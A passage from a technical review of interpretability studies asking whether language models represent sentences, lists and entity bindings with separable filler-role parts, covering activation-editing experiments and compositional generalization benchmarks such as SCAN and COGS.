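DISCOVER then approximated the period vectors with a formula. With suitable roles, the decoders did as well on the formula's vectors as on the models' own for simple sentences, and about as well for lists. For complex sentences, they did better on the formula's vectors, often much better. At the middle layer of OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-OSS, accuracy was 71% with the model's own vectors and 96% with the formula's. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the formula removes noise from a code that the model follows only approximately. They take this to support "limitivism", the view that networks approach symbol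 systems without fully implementing them.

For complex sentences, roles based on word order worked best, ahead of grammatical roles such as subject. The researchers suspected that this was because the decoders had to output the words in order, so they trained new decoders to output the sentence's grammatical structure, but word-order roles still did best. The vector at the period therefore seems to encode something closer to a list of words than a grammatical analysis. Vectors elsewhere may differ. Soulos and colleagues mention an earlier study of BERT in which positions in a grammatical tree fitted a whole-sentence vector better than word order did.

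Edits to the period vectors also worked nearly as often as the decoders could read unedited vectors. Each edit replaced one word in a list of five, or one noun in a sentence such as "The spy helped the poet, and the baker called the pilot". But a newly trained decoder read the results, so these edits don't show that the language model itself uses the period in this way.

*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary et al., 2025) suggests that this depends on the model. The researchers fine-tuned three language models on questions about short sets of facts and rules, then set the activations of selected tokens to zero. In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, the model still answered well when they zeroed every token except the periods and question marks, but badly when they zeroed only the periods and question marks. The same was true of one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and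 of none in Gemma.

Chauhan and colleagues also swapped the representation of the first period between two texts. They tested whether replacing the period after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple" would make the model answer as if the text had said that Ben was purple. In DeepSeek this worked about 60% of the time at one layer and about 20% at the others, and it had almost no effect in Gemma. These aren't the same versions of the models that McCoy and colleagues studied, and the extra training may have changed them. Still, a period's representation can contain a recoverable copy of a sentence even if the model doesn't use that copy to answer questions.

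### Six tasks in one language model

To find out whether a language model uses such codes itself, McCoy and colleagues approximated every vector that varied with the input, at all layers, and let the model produce its own answer. They did this for the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS on six tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Calculate, for example, 7 + −6 × 3 |
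| Syllogisms | Choose which of four conclusions follows from two premises |
| Code execution | Predict what a short Python function does to a list |
| Passivization | Turn an active sentence into a passive one |
| Tense reinflection | Put a past-tense sentence into the present |
| Question formation | Turn a statement into a yes/no question |

GPT-OSS answered 76% of the syllogisms correctly and at least 94% of the questions in each of the other tasks.

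The best role scheme treats each token's vector as a code for that token and everything before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" contains "The", "spy" and "helped". Each word's role combines its own position in the structure with that of the token whose vector contains it, so "spy" has one role in the vector at "helped" and another in the vector at "poet". This allows a word to affect different parts of the sentence in different ways. For example, "tall" in "the tall poet helped the spy" describes the poet but not the spy.

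With these roles, the model did almost as well on the formula's vectors as on its own. The largest difference in accuracy was 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector encodes only its own token generally did worse, so the vectors seem to hold several filler-role pairs. Roles based on word order came close in the three grammatical tasks, and the better scheme had more roles in five of the six. Its small lead there is weak evidence by itself that the model represents grammatical positions.

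### Changing words and moving them

The researchers then tried 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS. To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", they edited the vectors for every token after the first "The", including the period. From each of these vectors, they subtracted the vector for "spy" in the appropriate role, then added the vector for "astronaut". If the edit works, the model should answer as if the sentence had contained "astronaut".

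On average, 90.3% of edits had the intended result. These are some of the types:

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change a number, such as 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in an expression | 97.8% |
| Change an element of a list in code | 99% |
| Change how many times a function repeats a list | 100% |
| Change which function the code calls | 95% |
| Change which list the function receives | 96% |
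| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

Nine of these ten figures are above the overall average, so the edits missing from the table must have been less successful on average. The researchers made only 100 edits of each type because the experiments were resource-intensive.

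Edits that move something are the most informative, because they keep the filler and change its role. For example, one edit moved "polite" to turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into "The polite economists stopped the tourists." Moving a relative clause is harder, since it requires many changes to the vectors and may affect the grammar. In the examples, the clause moved from a singular noun to a plural one, so the model had to make one of the clause's verbs plural in its answer, which it usually did.

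McCoy and colleagues repeated the edits but changed only the vectors for the tokens they were targeting. Changing a word or number still worked nearly as well, but changing an element's position worked much less often. The model seems to store a word's identity mainly at the word itself and to spread information about structure over several tokens. A researcher who edited one token at a time could easily conclude that the model had no separate representation of position. Ferry and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they edited single tiles on their boards.

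### Sentence structure or word order?

Moving an adjective also changes its place in the word order, so the edits might have worked without affecting any grammatical position. To separate the two explanations, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits like these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
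- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

Both edits move "popular" from fifth place to eighth, but the first moves it from a phrase about the subject to the object, and the second moves it from the object to a phrase about the object. If the edits change only word order, the vectors for one edit should work just as well on the other sentence. If they change grammatical positions, the vectors for each edit should work only on its own sentence.

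The table shows the results for two tasks, with the accuracy for each of the two edits on its own sentence and on the other one:

| Task | Phrase in the sentence | Adjective moves | Own sentence | Other sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passivization | prepositional | later | 100%, 94% | 0%, 0% |
| Passivization | prepositional | earlier | 100%, 94% | 3%, 0% |
| Passivization | relative clause | later | 100%, 99% | 0%, 3% |
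| Passivization | relative clause | earlier | 100%, 100% | 53%, 7% |
| Tense | prepositional | later | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Tense | prepositional | earlier | 100%, 100% | 3%, 7% |
| Tense | relative clause | later | 98%, 100% | 4%, 38% |
| Tense | relative clause | earlier | 98%, 100% | 39%, 61% |

With prepositional phrases, the edits almost never worked on the wrong sentence, so they must change more than word order. The evidence from relative clauses is less clear, because edits for the wrong grammatical position succeeded up to 61% of the time. Perhaps the encoding also depends partly on word order, or the model represents some of these positions in similar ways. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the edits are sensitive to sentence structure in all eight cases. The lower success rates of mismatched edits support this, though in some cases those edits still often worked.

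### Are the pairs themselves made of parts?

All these edits could succeed even if the model had no separate representations of fillers and roles. In the letter example, suppose we replace the vector for second-position B, (2, 2), with an arbitrary one such as (9, −4). A researcher who knew this vector could still add or subtract it, and every edit would work. So these edits show that a list's code has filler-role pairs as parts, but not whether each pair has parts of its own or is an indivisible unit like the "John-as-subject" feature that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized.

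Only a systematic code lets one work out the vector for a pair without having seen it. In the original table, first-position A, B and C are (2, 1), (4, 2) and (6, 3), and second-position A and C are (1, 1) and (3, 3). The pattern implies that second-position B is (2, 2). If the code used (9, −4) instead, one could not work that out from the other vectors.

McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted DISCOVER again without certain pairs. For letter lists, they left out every example with A in first position, or B in second position, and so on, then tested the formula on lists that contained these pairs. The networks themselves had seen such lists in training, so the test examines how they represent familiar combinations. It does not test whether they can handle new combinations, a task on which networks often do badly.

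A formula could pass some of these tests without any knowledge of the missing pairs. Suppose a list has six letters and three of them are in positions that DISCOVER never saw them in. It can put the other three letters in the right places, leaving three letters and three gaps. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to fill the gaps, so guessing gives the right list one time in six. In general, the chance is 1/n! for n missing pairs:

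| Missing pairs in the example | Chance of guessing correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.8% |

Examples with a single missing pair therefore prove nothing, while those with four or five are a demanding test.

The researchers checked DISCOVER on two networks whose codes they had designed. One used a tensor product representation, and the other gave every filler-role pair an unrelated random vector. DISCOVER reproduced both codes well when it was fitted to all the pairs. When some pairs were left out of the fitting, it succeeded with the first network and failed completely with the second. Leaving out pairs therefore distinguishes two kinds of code that an ordinary fit can't tell apart.

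For most of the trained networks, DISCOVER did much better than guessing when several pairs were missing. There were three exceptions:

- the transformers that interleaved letters
- the earliest layer of some language models
- arithmetic in GPT-OSS

Changing a number in arithmetic worked 97.8% of the time. But in a preliminary test with two missing pairs, DISCOVER reached only 43% in arithmetic, below the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 94% for syllogisms and nearly 100% for the other four tasks. The model may represent a number and its position as a unit, but the failure could also have other causes, such as noise or a poor choice of roles.

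DISCOVER often found the pattern only with an added penalty that encouraged its formula to use fewer dimensions. Without the penalty, if the filler and role vectors are long enough, the formula can learn a separate vector for every pair, even when the network's code is systematic. In preliminary tests on three language models with five missing pairs, the penalty raised accuracy from 0% to between 86% and 90%. The penalty changed only the formula, so it couldn't have created a pattern in the networks' activations.

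These tests used even more uniform sentences than the others did. In the language-model experiments, every test sentence followed one template, so the subject, for example, was always in the same position. This ensured that a missing filler-role pair was missing under any plausible definition of the roles. As a result, the experiments show that fillers combine systematically with some kind of role, but not whether that role is grammatical or just a position in the sequence.

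Ordinary text would be a harder test of the whole approach. The researchers generated all their sentences from templates or small grammars, and a simple program could solve the tasks perfectly. They also had to supply the roles themselves, which they could do because they knew what structure each task required. They ran the detailed tests on a single language model because those tests took more than 3,000 hours of processor time. Other models might encode the same sentences differently, and nobody yet knows which roles would suit an unrestricted conversation.

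### Swapping a grammatical relation

A researcher can also test for shared structure without a formula for the whole sentence. If a grammatical relation has its own representation, the researcher should be able to find that representation in one construction and use it to change another construction.

Two studies have tried this with filler-gap dependencies, in which a phrase appears away from the place where we interpret it. In "Who did the teacher like?", "who" comes first but is the object of "like". Similarly, "the author" is the object of "liked" in "The author, the teacher liked", an example of topicalization. Linguists call the empty place the gap and the displaced phrase the filler, so "filler" here means that phrase, not any element with a role. Many linguists think a single mechanism underlies both constructions.

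*Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald, who used DAS to look for a shared representation in a 6.9-billion-parameter language model. They found evidence for one across seven constructions, though some constructions contributed more than others. Representations learned from a frequent construction, such as questions with "who" or "what", tended to work in rare ones. Representations learned from topicalization rarely transferred to other constructions.

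Desai and Nair ran a similar experiment on a small model that other researchers had trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by the age of 12. The model should predict an object such as "him" after "Did the teacher like", but a question mark after "Who did the teacher like". They used DAS to learn a single direction that represented whether a sentence had a filler (here, "who"). They then copied the value along this direction from a sentence with a filler into one without, and checked whether the model's predictions changed accordingly.

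They measured the effect by adding two logarithms. One shows how strongly the model favored the original continuation over the alternative before the swap, and the other how strongly it favored the alternative afterward. A score near zero means no effect, and Desai and Nair regard scores above 8 as strong. For the fully trained model, the average scores at the best layer were:

| Construction used to learn the direction | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
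|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Topicalization | 7.8 | 9.8 |

A direction learned from one construction therefore had a considerable effect on the other, but a smaller effect than on new examples of the same construction. Swaps also worked better when the fillers in the two sets of sentences were both animate or both inanimate. Desai and Nair conclude that the model has a shared representation that still depends on the construction and the words. This is a weaker kind of independence than linguists usually propose, since a fully general representation should have about the same effect everywhere.

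In the smaller model, rare topicalization helped with frequent questions more than the reverse. The opposite was expected, as in the larger model. The difference disappeared in versions of the smaller model with more training, so it may not reveal much about how the two constructions are related.

Scores were below 1 after a million tokens of training and about 3 after 10 million, and strong effects appeared only after about 50 million. Children show some sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies by about 18 months, when they have heard far less language. Desai and Nair infer that human learners need biases specific to language. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that this kind of model needs more text than the language a child has heard by that age to develop a representation that DAS can find.

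It is also unclear what the direction represents. The model could show the expected change by predicting punctuation instead of an object, and Desai and Nair acknowledge that punctuation may have influenced their results. The direction may encode only that the sentence can now end, rather than the dependency itself. Desai and Nair didn't test whether its effect also follows the grammatical restrictions on where a gap can occur, which would help to distinguish these possibilities.

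## How do language models keep track of which item goes with which?

Suppose a prompt states that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, then asks where Bob lives. To answer, a language model needs the pairings as well as the names and cities. It can't have learned the pairings in training, since the prompt could just as well have put Bob in Paris, so it must record them in its activations as it processes the text.

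Each token has its own vector, so the names and cities don't blend together as words do in a plain sum. But when the model reaches the question, it has to find the right city among the earlier tokens, so something in its activations must link "Bob" to "Rome".

### A shared tag

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) propose that the two members of a pair carry the same tag, called a binding ID, which links them without describing either one. Alice and Paris might both have tag 1, while Bob and Rome have tag 2. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the city with Bob's tag.

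The model could record the pairings in at least two other ways. It might rely on position and choose the city that comes just after Bob's name. Or it might bind the items directly, so that the activation for "Rome" contains Bob's name.

Feng and Steinhardt mostly used texts that place each person in a country's capital, for example Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They ran LLaMA-30b, a model with about 30 billion parameters, on a text, edited the activations of some names or countries while keeping the others fixed, and then asked where someone lived. Suppose a second text pairs Carol with Italy and Dan with Japan. After each of three edits to the first text, the accounts predict these answers about Alice:

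| Edit | Shared tag | Position | Direct binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace France's activations with Italy's | Rome | Rome | no clear answer |
| Exchange the positions of France and Thailand | Paris | Bangkok | Paris |
| Exchange the tags of France and Thailand | Bangkok | Paris | Paris |

The first edit tests what Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. Italy and France both come first in their texts, so they should have the same tag, and Alice should now go with Italy. The model did favor the answer for Italy, and its answer about Bob stayed the same. When they also replaced Alice with Carol, the model paired Carol with Italy and, when asked about Alice, gave all the countries roughly equal probabilities.

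The second edit tests position independence. These models apply information about position separately at every layer, so a researcher can change a token's apparent position without changing the rest of its activation. Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the positions of the two countries, and the model mostly kept the original pairings even after the swap was complete. A later position made a country somewhat more likely as an answer, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt therefore treat this effect as a general bias and not as part of the pairing, which seems reasonable.

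### Exchanging tags

To exchange the tags, the researchers had to separate them from the countries. They assumed that the two simply add up:

activation for France = vector for France + tag 1

They averaged the activations of first countries and of second countries over 500 samples, then subtracted the first average from the second. The particular countries should cancel out, leaving tag 2 minus tag 1. Adding this difference to France and subtracting it from Thailand should swap their tags. The edit resembles constituent surgery, except that it changes the role and keeps the filler. They estimated the tags of the names in the same way.

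Exchanging the tags of either the countries or the names should reverse the pairings. Exchanging both should restore them, because each name would again match its original country. The table gives the accuracy of the model's answers according to the original text:

| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| countries | 0% | 3% |
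| names | 0% | 1% |
| both | 97% | 99% |

Damage to the activations wouldn't explain these results. A model with damaged activations would still choose the right country about half the time, and a second damaging edit would be unlikely to undo the effect of the first. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The tags also worked in other kinds of text. For texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance, and then added tags from a different task. Tags from sentences about colored shapes brought accuracy to 71%, and tags from sentences about favorite foods brought it to 80%, compared with 88% for tags from the original task. Most of the tags' effect therefore didn't depend on the subject matter. A purely conjunctive code wouldn't allow this, because its unit for "green square" would have no part that could link Alice to France.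 The result is good evidence for role-filler independence, with "member of the first pair" as the role and France as the filler.

Feng and Steinhardt found such tags in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, LLaMA and Pythia, and the edits worked better in larger models. But they also found a task in which a model binds items directly. They gave Tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, a list of lettered options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", then copied in activations from a list with the letters swapped. Copying only the activations for the end of the word "Negative" and the space after it reversed the model's answers almost completely, even though this text was the same in both lists. These activations must have contained the letter, because the copy would have changed nothing if they had contained only the option and a tag for its place in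 the list.

### Tags for order

The experiments above show that the tags distinguish one pair from another, but not what else they represent. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argue that the tags mainly represent order. Their texts describe the contents of seven boxes. One text begins "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and the other five boxes contain a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat, in that order.

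They collected Llama2-7B's activations for the box named in the question and found a direction along which values increased from the first box to the last. They then asked about Box Z and moved its activation along this direction in equal steps. Without an edit, the model should answer "coffee". After one to six steps, it answered "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". It repeated "map" and skipped "coat", probably because each place in the order covers a range of values, so equal steps don't always land in the next range. Feng and Steinhardt similarly found that tags form a continuous space in which the model confuses tags that are too close together.

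Dai and colleagues put phrases such as "I will find out that" at the start of the text, which moved every box to a later token without changing the order of the boxes. The values along the direction correlated highly with that order and almost not at all with the length of the phrase, so the direction doesn't simply record how many tokens come before a box.

Tags can depend on the order in which items appear and still be compatible with position independence. Feng and Steinhardt moved activations that the model had already computed and tagged, and moving an activation at that stage doesn't change its tag.

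A tag for order is a fairly weak representation of a relation. Dai and colleagues rewrote their texts so that the objects and boxes were no longer related ("I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E"). The order values of each object and its corresponding box were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than before. The tag therefore seems to encode something like "second on the list", and the model relies on the second object usually belonging with the second box. That is enough for a simple list, but "Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm" links two cities to one person, so the model also has to represent which city is his birthplace and which is his home.

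Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts of this kind, in which Jose might be born in Austin and live in Berlin. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the activations of the cities formed a grid, with the order of the person along one axis and the order of the relation along the other. They asked questions like "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where the answer is Berlin because Sean lives in Perm. When they shifted the example city along the relation axis, the score fell for the original answer and rose for the same person's other city. Disturbing the grid also reduced accuracy much more than disturbing a random subspace. The person and the relation therefore seem to vary independently, although both axes record order rather than meaning, such as what it means to live somewhere.

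### Finding the answer by reference

Dai and colleagues (2024) examined only the activations in the question. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) followed the order tags from the story to the answer. In each story, two characters each put a drink in a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds.

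They found a pattern in Llama-3-70B-Instruct that they call a lookback. The model copies a tag to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to information the model may need. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the information forward. To answer a question about Carla and the cup, the model first uses their order tags to look up the tag of the right drink, then uses that tag to look up the word "coffee".

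To test the second step, the researchers wrote another story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the activation at the last token of this prompt into the original run. The result should depend on what the activation contains:

| Content of the copied activation | Answer |
|---|---|
| nothing that affects the answer | coffee |
| the order tag of the right drink (first) | beer |
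| the drink itself | tea |

Copying the activation at a layer between 34 and 52 consistently made the model answer "beer". Copying it after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases. "Beer" isn't the correct answer to either prompt, so the model must have applied a tag from one story to the contents of the other rather than copied an answer. The role therefore has an effect of its own at layers 34 to 52, before the model retrieves the filler.

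Prakash and colleagues also explain why some swaps have no effect. When they exchanged the order tags of the characters and containers early on, the model copied the new tags to both the pointer and the address. These still matched, so the answer stayed the same. The answer changed only if the researchers kept the activations of the drinks fixed, which left the old addresses in place. Similarly, when Feng and Steinhardt exchanged the tags of both names and countries, the model returned to its original answers.

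### Several mechanisms at once

Prakash and colleagues' stories have two pairs, and Feng and Steinhardt's texts have two or three. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used longer lists and found that order tags became less reliable. They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and distinguished three ways of finding an answer. Suppose the original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and the question is what Tim loves. A second text reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer:

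| Mechanism | What the activation carries | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| none of the three | nothing that affects the answer | tea |
| positional | "second pair" | jam |
| lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

When a list had 20 items, the positional mechanism controlled a small Gemma model's answers near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it correctly predicted only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers were items close to the predicted one, as if the model represented position only roughly.

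The other two mechanisms are more precise. The lexical mechanism is most important when the answer is the last item in its group, such as "tea" in "Tim loves tea". The activation for "tea" can contain information about Tim because the model has already processed his name. If the question is who loves tea, the answer is "Tim", and its activation can't contain information about "tea" because that word comes later. The model then relies more on the reflexive mechanism, which points directly to a particular word.

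A swap that gives "pie" might only have copied the answer. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used second texts whose answer, such as "cod", didn't occur in the original. At the layer they were studying, the swap no longer produced the second text's answer, so it must have carried a pointer to the answer, which the original text didn't contain. One layer later, the swap did produce that answer, because by then the activation contained the word.

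They combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of the item in group *i*:

score(*i*) = position term + lexical term + reflexive term

The position term is a bell curve centered on the predicted position and wider in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single item. The researchers fitted the formula to the results of swaps in the small Gemma model, then compared its predicted probabilities with the model's in cases they had held back. A similarity of 1 means that the two sets of probabilities are identical. In this task each group had three items, and the answer could be any of them:

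| Formula | Answer first | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the position term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position term only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

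Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the full formula's average score of 0.95 as 95% agreement, but this doesn't mean it predicts 95% of answers. They compare it with 0.44 for a model that uses position alone. Much of the difference comes from treating position as exact, since a blurred position term alone averages about 0.76. The other mechanisms still matter, especially for answers at the beginning or end of a group.

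These results limit the evidence for role-filler independence. "Second pair" is a role that any item can fill. The lexical mechanism instead identifies a drink by a particular person's name, so one filler serves as the label for another. The reflexive mechanism is even less independent, because its pointer works only if a particular word is in the text. A swap with two pairs might suggest that the model uses one general tag, even though it would use a mixture of methods for a longer list.

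A role can also be relative to the token being processed. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes language models that store information about both the current entity and the previous one at a single token. The vector for "the current entity has this trait" is largely perpendicular to the vector for "the previous entity has this trait", so the two sets of traits can coexist without blending. But the models make only limited use of the previous entity's information. Newer frontier models can do a task that depends on this information, so they may have better ways of binding.

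### How binding develops in training

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer from scratch to follow chains of variables. For example, if a program contains the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, the value of z is 8. Each program had 16 such lines, some of them irrelevant, and a final line asking for the value of a variable. The model learned the task in three phases:

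1. In the first 800 steps of training, it learned to answer with a number, but its accuracy was only about 12%.
2. It then learned to choose numbers from the first two lines, which raised accuracy to 56% because long chains often start there.
3. Later it learned to follow the chains, and accuracy eventually exceeded 99.9%.

Wu and colleagues traced the third method by replacing the model's activations with those from a program that had a different starting number. When the number was in a later line, the model generally moved it along the chain line by line through successive layers. When it was in the first line, the fully trained model often still sent it straight to the last token. The model had kept the early shortcut and added a general method for cases where the shortcut fails, which can't be seen from its near-perfect accuracy. Tests that used only programs with the number in the first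 line would mostly show the shortcut, and tests that left those programs out would show little sign of it.

The general method seems to represent numbers and variable names separately. Wu and colleagues found 10 directions that identified the number on a line and 26 that identified the variable's name. Swapping the number directions had the intended effect 92% of the time, and swapping the name directions 87%. These figures correspond to the Cause score in *RAVEL*. Fully establishing that the two are independent would also require something like the Iso score, to check that changing the name doesn't change the number.

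### Binding in images

Models that process both images and text have to keep track of which color goes with which shape. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that these models use an object's place in the image as a tag that doesn't depend on its other features. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, find the object's place, and others use that place to retrieve its features. An object's place in an image works much like an item's place in a list.

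The tag may extend beyond the object. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) showed a model a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, then replaced the activations for each side with those for the opposite side of another image. The model's answer switched from red to blue when the replacement included the strips of background around the squares. The paper concludes that the background also carries information about the order of the objects, so a swap limited to the squares would miss part of the tag.

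Training on images may also change how a model binds items in text. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applies Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test to texts with up to eight objects. Models trained only on text relied mainly on position, while models trained on images mainly matched the content of the items. The image-trained models also performed better on inputs unlike their training data, even though position is the more general kind of tag because it doesn't depend on what the items are.

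## Do networks with separable parts handle new combinations?

A network that represents color and shape separately should be able to recognize a purple triangle even if it has seen only purple squares and green triangles. Most of the experiments described so far edited representations of familiar combinations, so they leave open whether networks can use their parts in this way. It is easy to confuse three different questions here:

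| Question | Typical test |
|---|---|
| Does the network respond correctly to new combinations? | Keep some combinations out of its training, then test it on them |
| Do its representations have separable parts? | Replace part of an activation and check the answer |
| Do different weights do different jobs? | Remove some weights and check which abilities remain |

A network can have separable parts and still get new combinations wrong. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) describes a system that represents shape and color separately but has a strong bias toward red, so it might label a blue circle as a red circle. A table of stored answers, by contrast, can give correct responses without having separable parts.

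### What the benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks measure behavior, and some demand more than others. Vegner and colleagues compare them using three levels of systematicity that Robert Hadley defined in 1994:

- Weak: the network can handle new combinations of familiar words, provided that each word is in a grammatical position it occupied somewhere in training.
- Quasi-systematicity: the network can also do this when one clause contains another.
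- Strong: the network can handle words in positions they never occupied in training, including inside embedded clauses.

The table shows how they classify some language tests. In SCAN, the task is to translate commands into actions. The other two benchmarks appear below.

| Benchmark | What is new in the test | Level |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random split | A random selection of commands | Weak |
| SCAN, held-out word | A word that the network has seen only on its own, now in a longer command | Strong, but without embedding |
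| PCFG SET, systematicity | Two operations that never came one after the other in training | Weak |
| PCFG SET, productivity | More than eight operations in a sequence | At least quasi |
| COGS | Words in new roles, new structures and deeper embedding | Strong |

A high score on the random split of SCAN is weak evidence that a network can handle new combinations. Even if the network trains on only 2% of the data, each test command without a conjunction has already appeared in training about eight times on average.

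Hadley's levels are harder to apply to images because researchers have no agreed theory of how the parts of a picture combine. Vegner and colleagues think several image benchmarks test weak systematicity at most. In these datasets, for example, a color always fills a shape and never its outline, so the network doesn't have to use a familiar color in a new role.

### Replacing a word with a synonym

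Researchers can also run substitution tests on a network's inputs. In *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues trained networks on PCFG SET, an artificial task that involves following instructions to edit strings of letters. For example, "repeat A B C" should produce A B C A B C.

They then introduced synonyms. If "double" means the same as "repeat", replacing one with the other should leave the output unchanged, whereas an interchange intervention normally has to change the output in a particular way. In one version of the test, the two synonyms were equally common and occurred in similar contexts. In the other, one synonym occurred only in very short instructions, so the network could recognize the two as synonyms only by their effect on the output.

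Hupkes and colleagues also tested whether networks treat a phrase in the same way as its value. In arithmetic, 14 − (2 + 3) equals 14 − 5. They made each network process the inner parts of an instruction first, and compared the final result with the network's output for the original instruction. The table shows how consistent the outputs were in each test:

| Replacement | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | Transformer |
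|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms from similar contexts | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Synonyms, one from short instructions only | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Parts worked out first | 46% | 59% | 54% |

The convolutional network, which builds up its representation from short stretches of the input, did well only when the synonyms had similar distributions in Harris's sense. It seems to have learned mainly that the words occur in the same places, and less that they do the same thing. The transformer depended much less on similar distributions.

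The low scores in the last row are harder to interpret. The training data never spelled out more than five letters for an operation to work on, but an inner operation can produce a longer result, so some of the inconsistency may come from unfamiliar inputs. Hupkes and colleagues didn't tune the networks for the task, and they present the scores as an illustration of their tests, not as general findings about the three types of network.

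### Constituency tests as a task

Linguists use constituency tests to find the units of a sentence. Chakraborty, Cheung and O'Donnell (2023), in *Systematic Generalization by Finetuning?*, trained two existing language models, BART and T5, to perform such tests. The models learned to replace a phrase with a pronoun, turn a sentence into a question, and form clefts such as "It was Michael that passed the salt". They also learned to switch between two constructions that certain verbs allow, such as "gave the boy a book" and "gave a book to the boy".

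In the hardest condition, the models had to handle a combination that wasn't in their training, with new verbs. For example, a model might have to turn "What did the painter spray the wall with?" into "What did the painter spray onto the wall?" after training on this switch in plain statements but not in questions. In a comparison version, the researchers reduced every noun phrase to its main word, so the models no longer had to identify where each phrase began and ended.

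These are the scores for clefts on BLEU, a measure of how closely the output's wording overlaps with the correct sentence (100 is a perfect match):

| Condition | BART, full phrases | BART, main words | T5, full phrases | T5, main words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combination, new verbs | 70 | 82 | 81 | 86 |
| Familiar combination, familiar verbs | 97 | 98 | 97 | 99 |

The scores overstate the models' ability because both models often copied the input without making the change, and an unchanged sentence still shares most of its words with the correct answer. Both had particular trouble with phrases like "a plate of food". When BART was asked to change "It was a plate of food that John gave to the little boy" to end in "gave the little boy", it only dropped the words "of food". In the hardest condition, it transformed 90.7% of sentences correctly when the phrases were single words, but none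 that contained a phrase like "a plate of food". It evidently had difficulty treating the whole phrase as a unit.

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the models probably lack a human-like representation of constituents and rely on surface cues, such as copying the first word. The errors fit this explanation, but a model could also represent the phrase correctly and still fail to use that representation in a task it learned from a few thousand examples. The researchers also infer that the models hadn't learned how verbs take their objects, because they performed better on familiar verbs. But BART didn't consistently do better on familiar verbs. On new combinations, it scored 81 on questions with new verbs and 72 on questions with familiar ones, though the test with familiar verbs was small.

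### The hedgehog problem

In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) asked whether a network that has seen a noun only as a subject can understand it as an object. They trained small networks to translate English sentences into logical formulas. The word "hedgehog" appeared in only one training sentence, "A hedgehog ate the cake", and the networks then had to interpret sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". Other tests involved new verb forms or new sentence structures, bringing the total to 21 kinds of generalization.

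The networks translated 96% to 99% of ordinary test sentences correctly, but on average only 16% to 35% of those that required generalization. The researchers repeated the experiment with 100 training examples for each key word instead of one. The extra examples kept "hedgehog" as a subject, so its use as an object was still new. The table shows the accuracy for three kinds of generalization, with "two-way" meaning that the recurrent network reads the sentence in both directions:

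| Generalization | Training examples of the word | Transformer | Recurrent, two-way | Recurrent, one-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun: subject to object | 1 | 31% | 5% | 18% |
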